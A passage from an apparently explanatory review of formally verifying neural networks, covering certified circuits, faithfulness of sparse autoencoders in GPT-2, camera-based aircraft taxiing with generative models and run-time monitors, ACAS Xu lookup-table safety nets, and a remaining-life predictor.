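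| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled / proved | Seconds per circuit, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 / 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 / 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 / 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region and are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. The sampled circuits seem to have often lacked just a few parts.

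Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose three units compute *x₂*, *x₁* and *x₁*, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of *x₁* cancel, so the output is *x₂*. Removing any one unit changes the output, but removing both copies of *x₁* does not. A program that removes one part at a time would keep all three units, even though the one computing *x₂* is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has to meet both guarantees and certain conditions hold for the regions.

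*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different weakness, which is that the circuit for "crocodile" may change if someone replaces a few of the photographs used to find it. The method repeatedly deletes a random selection of the examples, searches for a circuit each time and counts how often each part appears. It keeps the parts that almost always appear and leaves out those without a clear result.

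Suppose each example is deleted with a probability of 90% and a part appears in more than 95% of the circuits. Changing five examples can matter only when at least one of them survives the deletion, which has a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The part's share can therefore fall by at most 41 percentage points, to just over 54%, so it still appears in most circuits. Under the slightly stronger published theorem, the part would still pass the original threshold, but 54% is below a threshold of 95%. The guarantee also holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs.

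This guarantee concerns the choice of parts and does not establish that the circuit behaves like the network. If nearly all the photographs showed crocodiles in water, a part that responds to water rather than to crocodiles could still be stable. In tests on image networks and GPT-2, the certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate than ordinary ones, but the guarantee does not cover these measurements. Neither kind of guarantee requires anyone to know what the circuit computes.

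### When the explanation describes a substitute

A unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to approximate part of the model using *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They then label each feature. *Sparse autoencoders* approximate the values that pass between layers, and *transcoders* approximate the calculation inside a layer. The labels describe the second network, so they explain the model only as far as the two match.

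Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which a request about growing a pathogen activates features for biological culture. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and someone who relied on them would let the request through. In GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after to 0.27 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 means no change. The transcoder for the same model did better, at 0.70.

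Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to put an upper limit on the difference between model and substitute. For each layer, they took a set of internal values around those produced by reworded sentences and proved that, within this set, no value in the substitute's output differed from the model's by more than some number δ. In GPT-2, δ was larger in later layers. Their search for bad cases also found larger actual differences there, so the increase was not just due to an overly cautious proof.

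Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind reduced δ by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since its next-word prediction changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Joining them would require showing that every output of one layer lies within the set of inputs assumed for the next, as with successive doses in Vancomycert. The assumed sets are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

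### Will this work for larger networks?

The main reasons for optimism come from the two shortest steps from network to proof. Splitting the transformer into its paths reduced the computation four-million-fold while lowering the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points, and the same program worked on all 151 networks. Wu and colleagues' failed proofs also led them to networks they had misunderstood. An engineer could use such proofs to check an explanation of a network before relying on it, even if the accuracy bound is too low to be useful in itself.

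But cutting the computation from 34 million operations to two million lowered the proven bound by another 25 points, even on a one-layer network whose task a programmer could write in one line. None of these three projects proved a bound over all inputs for a network with more than one layer, and worst-case errors grow with every layer. Ladner and Althoff's results for GPT-2 suggest the same problem, although they concern existing substitutes, not the best possible ones. The work on circuits doesn't settle the question, because it relies on ordinary verifiers and doesn't try to shorten proofs by explaining the network.

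The pessimistic reading therefore has more support at present for networks trained in the usual way. But nobody has proved that large networks lack short, faithful explanations, and the improvement from retraining suggests that developers could make networks easier to explain. Gross and colleagues leave the question open. They argue that when a proof cannot be shortened, it is because researchers do not understand the network well enough, so progress depends on whether interpretability can scale.

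## An aircraft steered by camera: missing specifications and run-time monitors

Every network proof so far began with a set of inputs that someone could write down, such as all distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet or all lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Writing down this set is the hardest step when the input is a photograph. TaxiNet is an experimental network that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway. It uses the image from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading deviates from the runway's direction.

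Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked with a small version of this network for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of the Reluplex team.) A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here *p* is the distance from the centreline in metres, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle, both in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and parallel to it, the formula steers it back by 3.7 degrees. If the network wrongly estimates that it is 1 metre off on the other side, the formula steers it further out.

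### A requirement in metres, an input in pixels

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives a safety requirement for taxiing that fits on one line: the aircraft's true distance from the centreline must stay below 2 metres. This is precise, but it concerns the aircraft. For the network, one might require the estimate to be within half a metre of the truth. If f(x) is the estimate for an image *x*, the requirement is

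|f(x) − p| ≤ 0.5, for every position *p* and every image *x* that the camera could take there

A solver can handle the inequality, but "every image that the camera could take there" is hard to specify. In the ACAS Xu properties, the corresponding part was a short list of ranges. Here, someone would have to define, in terms of each pixel's brightness, what a runway looks like from 3 metres left of the centreline. The definition would have to cover worn paint and skid marks, as well as the night, rain and low visibility that *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists among the conditions for autonomous taxiing. Katz and colleagues conclude that one would have to define all images "that look like a runway", which nobody knows how to do.

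Leaving out the condition and allowing every image would make the requirement unrealizable. The same image would count as a possible view from both 8 metres left and 8 metres right, and no estimate is within half a metre of both. Using a collection of real photographs avoids this problem, but a proof would then cover only those photographs. Even the small version of TaxiNet, which takes images of 8 × 16 pixels, accepts about 10³⁰⁸ different images if each pixel has 256 levels of grey, though nearly all of them are noise.

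If the possible images were defined exactly, the requirement might turn out to be unrealizable again, because the views from 8 metres left and 8 metres right could be identical in thick fog. The engineers would have to exclude such fog from the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and then find a way to recognise it.

Researchers therefore prove something else about the network and argue that it is close enough to what they wanted.

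### Small changes to known photographs

Proofs of local robustness avoid the definition by starting from an existing photograph. They show that if each pixel changes slightly, the network's answer stays the same or, if it is an estimate in metres, changes by at most a stated amount.

Researchers often summarise such proofs for a whole set of test images. The *standard accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. The *certified accuracy* counts only those for which a verifier has also proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give both for the image networks from which Kaulen built his benchmark of hard problems. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so "2 steps" means that each value may change by up to 2:

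| CIFAR-10 photographs | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, ordinary width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 steps, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 steps, ordinary width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 steps, wider network | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Training these networks to be more robust makes them less accurate on unaltered photographs. Kaulen trained each network for the change in its row, and among those with the same design, the one trained for 8 steps misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs. The certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, which leaves some cases undecided. In the first two rows, the wider network looks less robust, but if all the undecided cases proved robust, it would reach 74.61% and the ordinary one 72.62%.

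A change of 8 steps is barely visible. A hangar's shadow might darken a pixel from 200 to 150, a change of 50 steps, so a proof about a runway photograph may not cover the same spot an hour later. For this reason, Katz and colleagues object that local robustness covers noise but misses differences in lighting or skid marks. Local robustness also doesn't establish that the answer is right, since a network that always returned "0 metres" would be perfectly robust but would never steer the aircraft back from the edge.

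One of the competition's benchmarks replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movements. Its 100 networks recognise objects in indoor scenes, and the camera moves by up to 0.00001 metres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark's developers used a dense three-dimensional scan of the scene to calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. The verifier must consider every combination of values within these limits. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6.

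An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves 0.00001 metres in two millionths of a second. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 such proofs, for a single direction and unchanged lighting. The pixel limits also allow combinations that no camera position produces, so some of the six counterexamples may be images the camera could never take.

### Replacing the camera with a network

Katz and colleagues took a different approach and trained a second network to produce the images. They used a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The work had four steps:

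1. They collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane at positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off, all on one 200-metre stretch of runway.
2. They trained a generator that takes the position, the heading and two further numbers and returns an image. The two extra numbers are meant to capture whatever else varies, such as which part of a centreline dash is visible.
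3. Verifiers could not easily handle this generator, so they trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it.
4. They connected the output of this network to the input of the taxiing network.

The combined network takes four inputs and returns estimates of position and heading, which the formula converts into a steering angle. The network still computes an image internally, but engineers no longer have to mention pixels in a specification. They can write "position from 4.0 to 4.2 metres, heading from 2 to 2.5 degrees, any values of the other two inputs", and a verifier can find the smallest and largest steering angles that could result.

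This makes a proof about the closed loop possible. With speed *v*, a distance *L* of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and a time step Δt, the aircraft moves according to

new p = p + v · Δt · sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering angles for each. They used these ranges and the two formulas to determine which cells the aircraft could be in after the next step. For example, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a heading of 2 to 2.5 degrees drifts 17 to 22 centimetres sideways in one second. A cell counts as possibly unsafe if it lies off the runway or can lead to another possibly unsafe cell. Because the calculation rounds outwards, it may classify a safe cell as possibly unsafe, but it never classifies an unsafe cell as safe.

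The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the centreline. The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position within the edges, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. The exceptions were near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. A second proof started from all positions on the runway with headings up to 10 degrees off. Within 16 seconds, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline and then never leaves it. (An aircraft that starts right at the edge and points outwards will cross the edge first, since the second proof concerns only where the aircraft ends up.)

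All this holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how well these match the simulator's images by using a verifier to find the closest generated image for each of the 10,000 training images. Most were close, and the worst match showed the edge line at a slightly different angle. But the network may respond differently to a real image than to a similar generated one. Proving local robustness around every generated image would extend the result to real images, but only those close enough to a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in future work. A comparison with training images still can't show that images of a wet runway or a different time of day would be close enough. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values often produced defective images.

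### Better models of the camera

The taxiing problem is no longer difficult for verifiers at this size. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems that check whether the combined network's output stays close to that of a simpler model. But Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original images were in colour and had 200 × 360 pixels. That is 216,000 values per image, compared with 128 in the version that Katz and colleagues verified.

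A harder example is a car that has to stop before an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 × 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes. Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator and divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later decided the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open, and started on colour images:

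| | Proved safe | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, the same generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The second row took 1,043 hours to compute on a GPU. In the third row, the tool had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

More than a third of the cells contain a counterexample, but the network probably did not cause most of them. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so at speed *v* it needs at least *v*²/(2 × 7.93) metres to stop. At 30 metres per second, this is 57 metres. By this formula, about 32% of the starting states leave too little distance for any controller to stop the car in time.

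For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator with what they call a stochastic world model. Its extra inputs stand for physical quantities such as the lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. With the older generators, a range of the extra inputs did not correspond to any clear range of conditions. On taxiing images not used to train either model, the world model's typical error per pixel was about 21% smaller than that of Katz and colleagues' simplified generator, which has about the same number of parameters. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with the world model.

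In the same study, the networks that interpreted images best were the hardest to verify. A large network that uses attention estimated the car's distance with an average error of 0.17 metres, but the tool proved only 10 cells safe in about ten GPU-hours. With a simpler network, whose error was 0.38 metres, it proved 120 cells safe.

These models are trained and tested on simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to a real camera. A better model makes it more plausible to assume that the model matches the camera, but proving this would require a definition of the possible images, which was missing at the start.

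Engineers can also use a simulator to search for failures without attempting a proof. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes doing this with Boeing's taxiing system and retraining the network. Such a search needs no definition of a runway image, because the simulator supplies the images.

### Watching the position instead of the pixels

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor watches an untrusted controller in operation and hands over to a trusted one when safety is at risk. This does not require a proof that a neural network is right, and the untrusted controller does not have to be a network at all. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot and the system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

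*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes such a system, which the avionics company Collins Aerospace built around Boeing's taxiing network. The aircraft must stay on the runway, and other instruments can measure its position. The monitor can therefore check this requirement in metres, without anyone having to specify what a runway looks like.

Call a state *recoverable* if the fallback, starting from there, keeps the aircraft safe from then on. The proof has to establish two things:

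1. The aircraft starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the monitor leaves the network in control, the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the network does in the meantime.

By induction, the aircraft is in a recoverable state at every check, so the fallback keeps it safe whenever the switch occurs. The argument does not depend on the network's weights, so even a network with random weights could not steer the aircraft off the runway.

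Suppose the fallback is to brake, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2.5 metres per second squared. At most half a second passes between one check and the moment when brakes ordered at the next check take hold. At speed *v*, the aircraft then travels at most

0.5v + v²/(2 × 2.5)

metres before it stops. At 5 metres per second, this is 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 metres. However the network steers, the aircraft cannot move further sideways than it travels. If the edge is 10 metres from the centreline and the monitor's position is accurate to half a metre, the network may keep control only while

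|measured distance from the centreline| + 0.5 + 0.5v + v²/5 ≤ 10

Suppose this holds at one check but not at the next, so the monitor triggers a stop. The true distance at the first check was at most half a metre more than the measured one, and the aircraft travels at most 0.5v + v²/5 metres after that check, so it stops before the edge. The proof assumes that the aircraft does not speed up between the two checks.

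At 5 metres per second, the rule takes control away from the network when the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the centreline. At 2 metres per second, the aircraft travels at most 1.8 metres before it stops, and the limit rises to 7.7 metres. Slowing down early can therefore avoid a full stop. The rule is stricter than necessary, because an aircraft on a runway seldom heads straight for the edge. A monitor that used the heading could allow larger deviations, but the proof would then need a bound on how sharply the network can turn the aircraft before the next check.

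### Morning images in the afternoon

The Collins system likewise has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Cofer gives two further reasons for slowing down first, which are that the network has more time to improve its estimate and the monitors have more time to reduce their uncertainty. The system uses several monitors, because none of them works all the time:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
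| GPS | adds up the velocity that GPS reports | preferred |
| Computer vision | finds the centreline by its edges and pattern, without learning | when GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | adds up measured accelerations | when neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | judges whether the image resembles the network's training data | to resume normal operation after slowing or halting |

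One component selects the monitor with the most reliable estimate, and another chooses the command. The team generated both from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. They used AGREE, the tool that the students used for their microwave ovens, to check the contracts between the components.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained two networks badly. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In the second, they slowed or halted the aircraft when they predicted that it would stray too far. According to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect in the network.

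Cofer does not report how many runs were made, how far the aircraft was from the centreline or how often it stopped unnecessarily. The demonstrations therefore show that the mechanism can catch a serious fault in the network, but not how reliably it does so. The abstract of *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) likewise claims only to show how such techniques "could be used to ensure safe operation".

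### What the monitor has to know

The proof depends on the accuracy of the monitor's position estimate, and the monitors in the Collins system are not fully independent. The vision monitor's estimate can reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If glare leads the vision monitor to mistake the edge line for the centreline, the error could spread to all three. If the vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, glare could cause errors in both at once.

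The vision monitor also has the same problem as the network. Its program is easier to read, but to prove that its error is at most half a metre, someone would still have to define the images it may receive. The inertial monitor needs no images, but its error grows with time. If its reading of the sideways acceleration is too high by 0.02 metres per second squared, its position estimate is off by another 0.01t² metres after *t* seconds. With an initial error of half a metre, the total error reaches 2.5 metres after about 14 seconds. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second would then have to slow down under the rule above, even if the monitor placed it exactly on the centreline.

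The network is useful even when GPS can locate the aircraft, because steering smoothly along the centreline requires a more accurate position estimate than monitoring does. The monitor can be off by half a metre, as long as the engineers know the limit of its error. The network can also keep steering if GPS fails for a while, while the inertial monitor's error is still small. But the network can work under assurance only where some trusted instrument also works. Cofer himself asks whether monitors and fallbacks will always be easier to verify than the network they guard.

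A monitor can also be too cautious. One that never let the aircraft move would satisfy the proof, just as a network that gave almost no drug satisfied the dosing contract. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly orders a halt once in 10,000 checks. The aircraft would then stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes of taxiing. The Collins team explicitly aimed to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. A less accurate monitor causes more of them, because its uncertainty uses up part of the distance that the rule allows.

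Finally, the fallback has to be safe in the conditions where the system uses it. On a wet runway, the brakes in the example might be only half as effective. The aircraft could then travel up to 12.5 metres while braking from 5 metres per second, which is further than the distance from the centreline to the edge. If the engineers had used the braking value for a dry runway, their proof would be valid, but the aircraft could still leave the runway when it was wet. An aircraft that stops on the runway is also still at risk from another aircraft that is about to land there.

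During take-off, the aircraft may no longer have room to stop. At 60 metres per second, stopping with the same brakes and delay takes 750 metres. If less runway remains, the trusted controller has to be able to complete the take-off. Cofer lists the decision to abort a take-off among the problems to tackle next, along with aborted landings and collision avoidance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a later flight test by Cofer and others of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the fallback has to be another manoeuvre, whose safety depends on what the other aircraft does.

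## Collision-avoidance safety nets: correcting a network with a lookup table

Engineers can check a collision-avoidance network more directly than one that steers by camera, because they train it to imitate a table that gives an answer for each listed situation. Before the first flight, they can compare the network with that table and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. The network and this small, exact table of corrections are together called a *safety net*.

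Such errors can be dangerous. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the closed loop and finds the compression unsafe.

### Storing the exceptions

Suppose a table has a million entries, each with the correct advisory for one combination of inputs. Engineers build the safety net in three steps:

1. They train a network on the whole table. They keep no entries back for testing, because they want the network to memorise the table.
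2. A program runs the network on all million inputs and compares each answer with the table.
3. Where the two differ, the program stores the input and the table's advisory in a list of exceptions.

If the network is right on 97% of the entries, the list contains 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 exceptions.

In flight, the sensors might report an intruder 4,870 feet away, at a bearing of 20 degrees and with a relative heading of 170 degrees. The system rounds these numbers to the nearest combination in the table, say 5,000 feet, 18 degrees and 171 degrees. It then looks for this combination in the list of exceptions. If it finds an entry, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network on the rounded numbers.

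The result always matches the table. If the network was right about this combination during the comparison, it will be right again, and if it was wrong, the list contains the correction. This holds whatever the network's weights are. If the network were right only 20% of the time, the combined system would still match the table, but the list would hold 800,000 exceptions and the system would save little or no memory.

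Expecting the network to be right again in flight assumes that it calculates exactly the same scores as during the comparison. If two scores are almost equal, a computer that rounds differently may choose the other advisory. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) avoids this problem by running the comparison on the software that will be used, or on an accurate simulation of it.

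### The first version: 304,000 boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a safety net that did not round its inputs, so they also had to check the network between the table's entries. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries. A verifier calculated which advisories the network could give anywhere in a box. The box passed if the table also gave each of those advisories there. If a box failed, they added its table entries to the safety net.

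Using all five inputs would have produced almost 37 billion boxes, so the team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters without vertical separation. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a sound tool based on bound propagation, checked them in about 15 minutes. The solvers Reluplex and Planet then ran for two to three days on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. In one configuration with 50 units per layer, the networks took up 122 MB and the exceptions only 162 kB. The 122 MB figure seems too high, since Jia and Rinard put all 45 of the original ACAS Xu networks, which also have 50 units per layer, at 2.4 MB. Even at that size, the networks would be much larger than the exceptions.

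In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, so a network that passes must give that advisory throughout the box. In the other boxes, the network may give any of the permitted advisories at any point. If the table changes from "weak left" to "strong left" somewhere in a box, the network can pass even if it switches at a different place.

It isn't obvious what the table's answer between two entries is, either. The original system interpolates the scores. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring entries are as follows, and the highest wins:

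| | Left | Right | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Second entry | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Halfway between | 5 | 5 | 6 |

"Straight ahead" scores best midway between the two entries, although it does not score best at either. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) point out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that this can happen in ACAS X. A check that accepted only the advisories that score best at the surrounding entries would reject a network that reproduced this behaviour perfectly.

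### The 2026 version: every grid point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center returned to the simpler comparison of single entries. They used HCAS and VCAS, open-source approximations of the horizontal and vertical systems. They also published their networks, exceptions and code, whereas the earlier team had not released what others would need to repeat its work.

They compared networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, and trained each design five times. They also tried two alternatives to ReLU: LeakyReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, and GELU, a smooth function. ReLU left the fewest exceptions, although earlier studies of other tasks had favoured LeakyReLU. Training the network to pick the best advisory also worked better than training it to reproduce the score of every advisory. The best designs had three to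 five layers with about 50 to 100 units each and represented at least 97% of the data correctly.

These are the final systems (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes):

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Average share correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
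| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report that in the median training run, the vertical networks left a percentage of exceptions 10 to 100 times lower than the horizontal ones did. They attribute this to larger training sets and to the absence of angles, which jump from 180 to −180 degrees. In the final systems, however, the vertical networks are wrong on 2.23% of the points and the horizontal ones on only 0.35%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though one very poor network among the nine could raise the average without affecting the median.

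A workstation processor needed less than 50 microseconds per query for either system. Since ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, speed is unlikely to be a problem.

### Almost three orders of magnitude smaller than what?

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) of memory that a purely table-based ACAS X would need. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller, and the vertical system is about 18 times smaller.

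But the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger system than the two that were compressed. The horizontal grid has 2,151,680 points, so a list of the correct advisories, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB. The list wouldn't have to store the inputs, because each entry's position identifies them. The same kind of list for the vertical system would take about 35 MiB. Both lists would be smaller than the safety nets that replace them and would contain no errors.

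One reason is that an exception takes up far more space than an entry in a plain list, because it has to include the inputs. Each exception in the published vertical system occupies about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues calculate that 17 bytes would be enough, which would reduce the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list. The horizontal system would still be larger than its list, since its networks alone take up 3.22 MiB.

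A fairer comparison might be with a table that contains the score for every advisory. At four bytes per score, this table would take about 41 MiB for the horizontal system and 1,250 MiB for the vertical one. But the safety nets return only the best advisory, so most of the saving over this table comes from discarding the scores, which doesn't require a network. Discarding them also removes information that the real system uses. Jia and Rinard mention that the scores help it cope with uncertain measurements, and according to Jeannin and colleagues, ACAS X adjusts them in flight to account for the ground or for coordination with another aircraft.

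### Inputs between the points

The two versions guarantee different things. Suppose a network correctly advises "strong left" at 1,000 and 1,500 feet, but "clear of conflict" at 1,250. The comparison at grid points misses the error because 1,250 is not on the grid. The box method would detect the error because it covers every distance from 1,000 to 1,500 feet.

Christensen and colleagues deal with this by rounding the inputs, so their network never receives 1,250. At 1,240 feet the system gives the table's advice for 1,000, and at 1,260 its advice for 1,500. The guarantee therefore holds for the rounded situation, which can differ considerably from the real one. The bearings on the horizontal grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 9,000 feet away, a 4.5-degree change shifts the assumed position by about 700 feet. For comparison, Jeannin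 and colleagues use a definition of near mid-air collision in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other. At 1,000 feet, the same rounding shifts the position by about 80 feet. Jia and Rinard also cite simulations in which advice from the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. This is good evidence that rounding is acceptable for this table, but only from simulated encounters. The "100% correct" in the 2026 paper refers only to the grid, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work.

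Rounding also makes other properties much easier to prove. Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a grid of 860,672 points, which included several speeds for each aircraft. Running the larger network on every point took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. A program can then check any property of single outputs by going through the results. The conventional verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds on the same network to check one of the ten ACAS Xu properties, that a nearby intruder from one side should trigger a strong turn.

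Even this simple method can miss grid points at the edge of the input region. Jia and Rinard checked the property separately at the 60 grid points inside its input region, which begins at a bearing of −0.4 radians. But an intruder at exactly −0.4 is closer to the grid value −0.471, outside the region, than to −0.314, so its bearing is rounded to a value they did not check. By their definition, the check should include every grid point to which an input in the region can be rounded, and there are 90 of these. The omission is easy to correct, since checking all 860,672 grid points takes less than a second.

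### Agreement with a table that may be wrong

A safety net also reproduces the table's mistakes. Jeannin and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a development version of ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to airliners. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a collision. They proved the formulas correct in a theorem prover, assuming that both aircraft fly straight except for the pilot's response to the advisory. Then they compared the formulas with the table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

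In one case, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal distance shrinks by 180 feet per second. If nobody intervenes, the two pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. But the table advises "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and they nearly collide about 20 seconds later. A safety net built from this table would give the same advice, and the comparison would count it as correct.

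Jeannin and colleagues traced this case mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, and the developers began to improve them. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, Jeannin's team found about 15 billion points (2.3%) where the table's advice could lead to a near collision but another advisory would have been safe. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory could guarantee safety.

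The 2.3% probably overstates the table's real errors. The model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it later. The analysis also ignored the system's in-flight adjustments. Still, it checked whether the advice avoids collisions, which comparing a network with its table cannot do.

### Larger tables and missing tables

HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full range of inputs would have about 1.2 billion points per network, more than 10,000 times the 53,792 they used. For the vertical system, the full grid would be about 30 times larger than the one they used. They warn against reading the sizes they report as estimates for a certified product.

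Checking such a grid is feasible. At Jia and Rinard's speed of about a million points per second, checking 40 networks with 1.2 billion points each would take 13 hours. Memory is the harder problem. If the networks were still wrong on 0.35% of the points, each would have 4.2 million exceptions. With five inputs, an exception needs 21 bytes, so the exceptions for all 40 networks would take about 3.5 GB, far more than the flight computer's 512 MB. Tighter packing would reduce the total, but the full table is also more complex, so the networks might make more errors.

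The number of points also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with 40 values each give about 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take more than 300 years to check at the same speed. For the taxiing network, even if each of the 128 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ images.

For images, the correct answers are also missing. Engineers had the collision-avoidance table before they trained a network, but no table gives the aircraft's distance from the centreline for every possible runway photograph. A team can label the photographs it has and store corrections for them, but the camera's next image will almost certainly not be among them.

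## A remaining-life predictor: what regulators accept as evidence

Collins Aerospace trained a neural network to estimate how much longer a bearing in aircraft equipment will last, so that airlines can replace the part when it needs replacing rather than on a fixed schedule. There is no table of right answers to check these estimates against either. The company worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to find out what formal proofs about such a network could contribute to certification. They published their report, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance"), in April 2023.

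EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that the estimate is for maintenance on the ground. Ladner and colleagues, whose competition uses three such networks as a benchmark, mention that these estimates could also inform pilots in flight. A wrong estimate could do more harm there, so a regulator would want stronger evidence.

### Stability and the direction of change

The network reads measurements from several sensors over a period of time. Write *x* for these readings and f(x) for the estimated remaining life. Two of the properties are, in general form,

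stability: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ h, for every x′ within a distance r of x

monotonicity: f(x′) ≤ f(x), whenever x′ shows more wear than x

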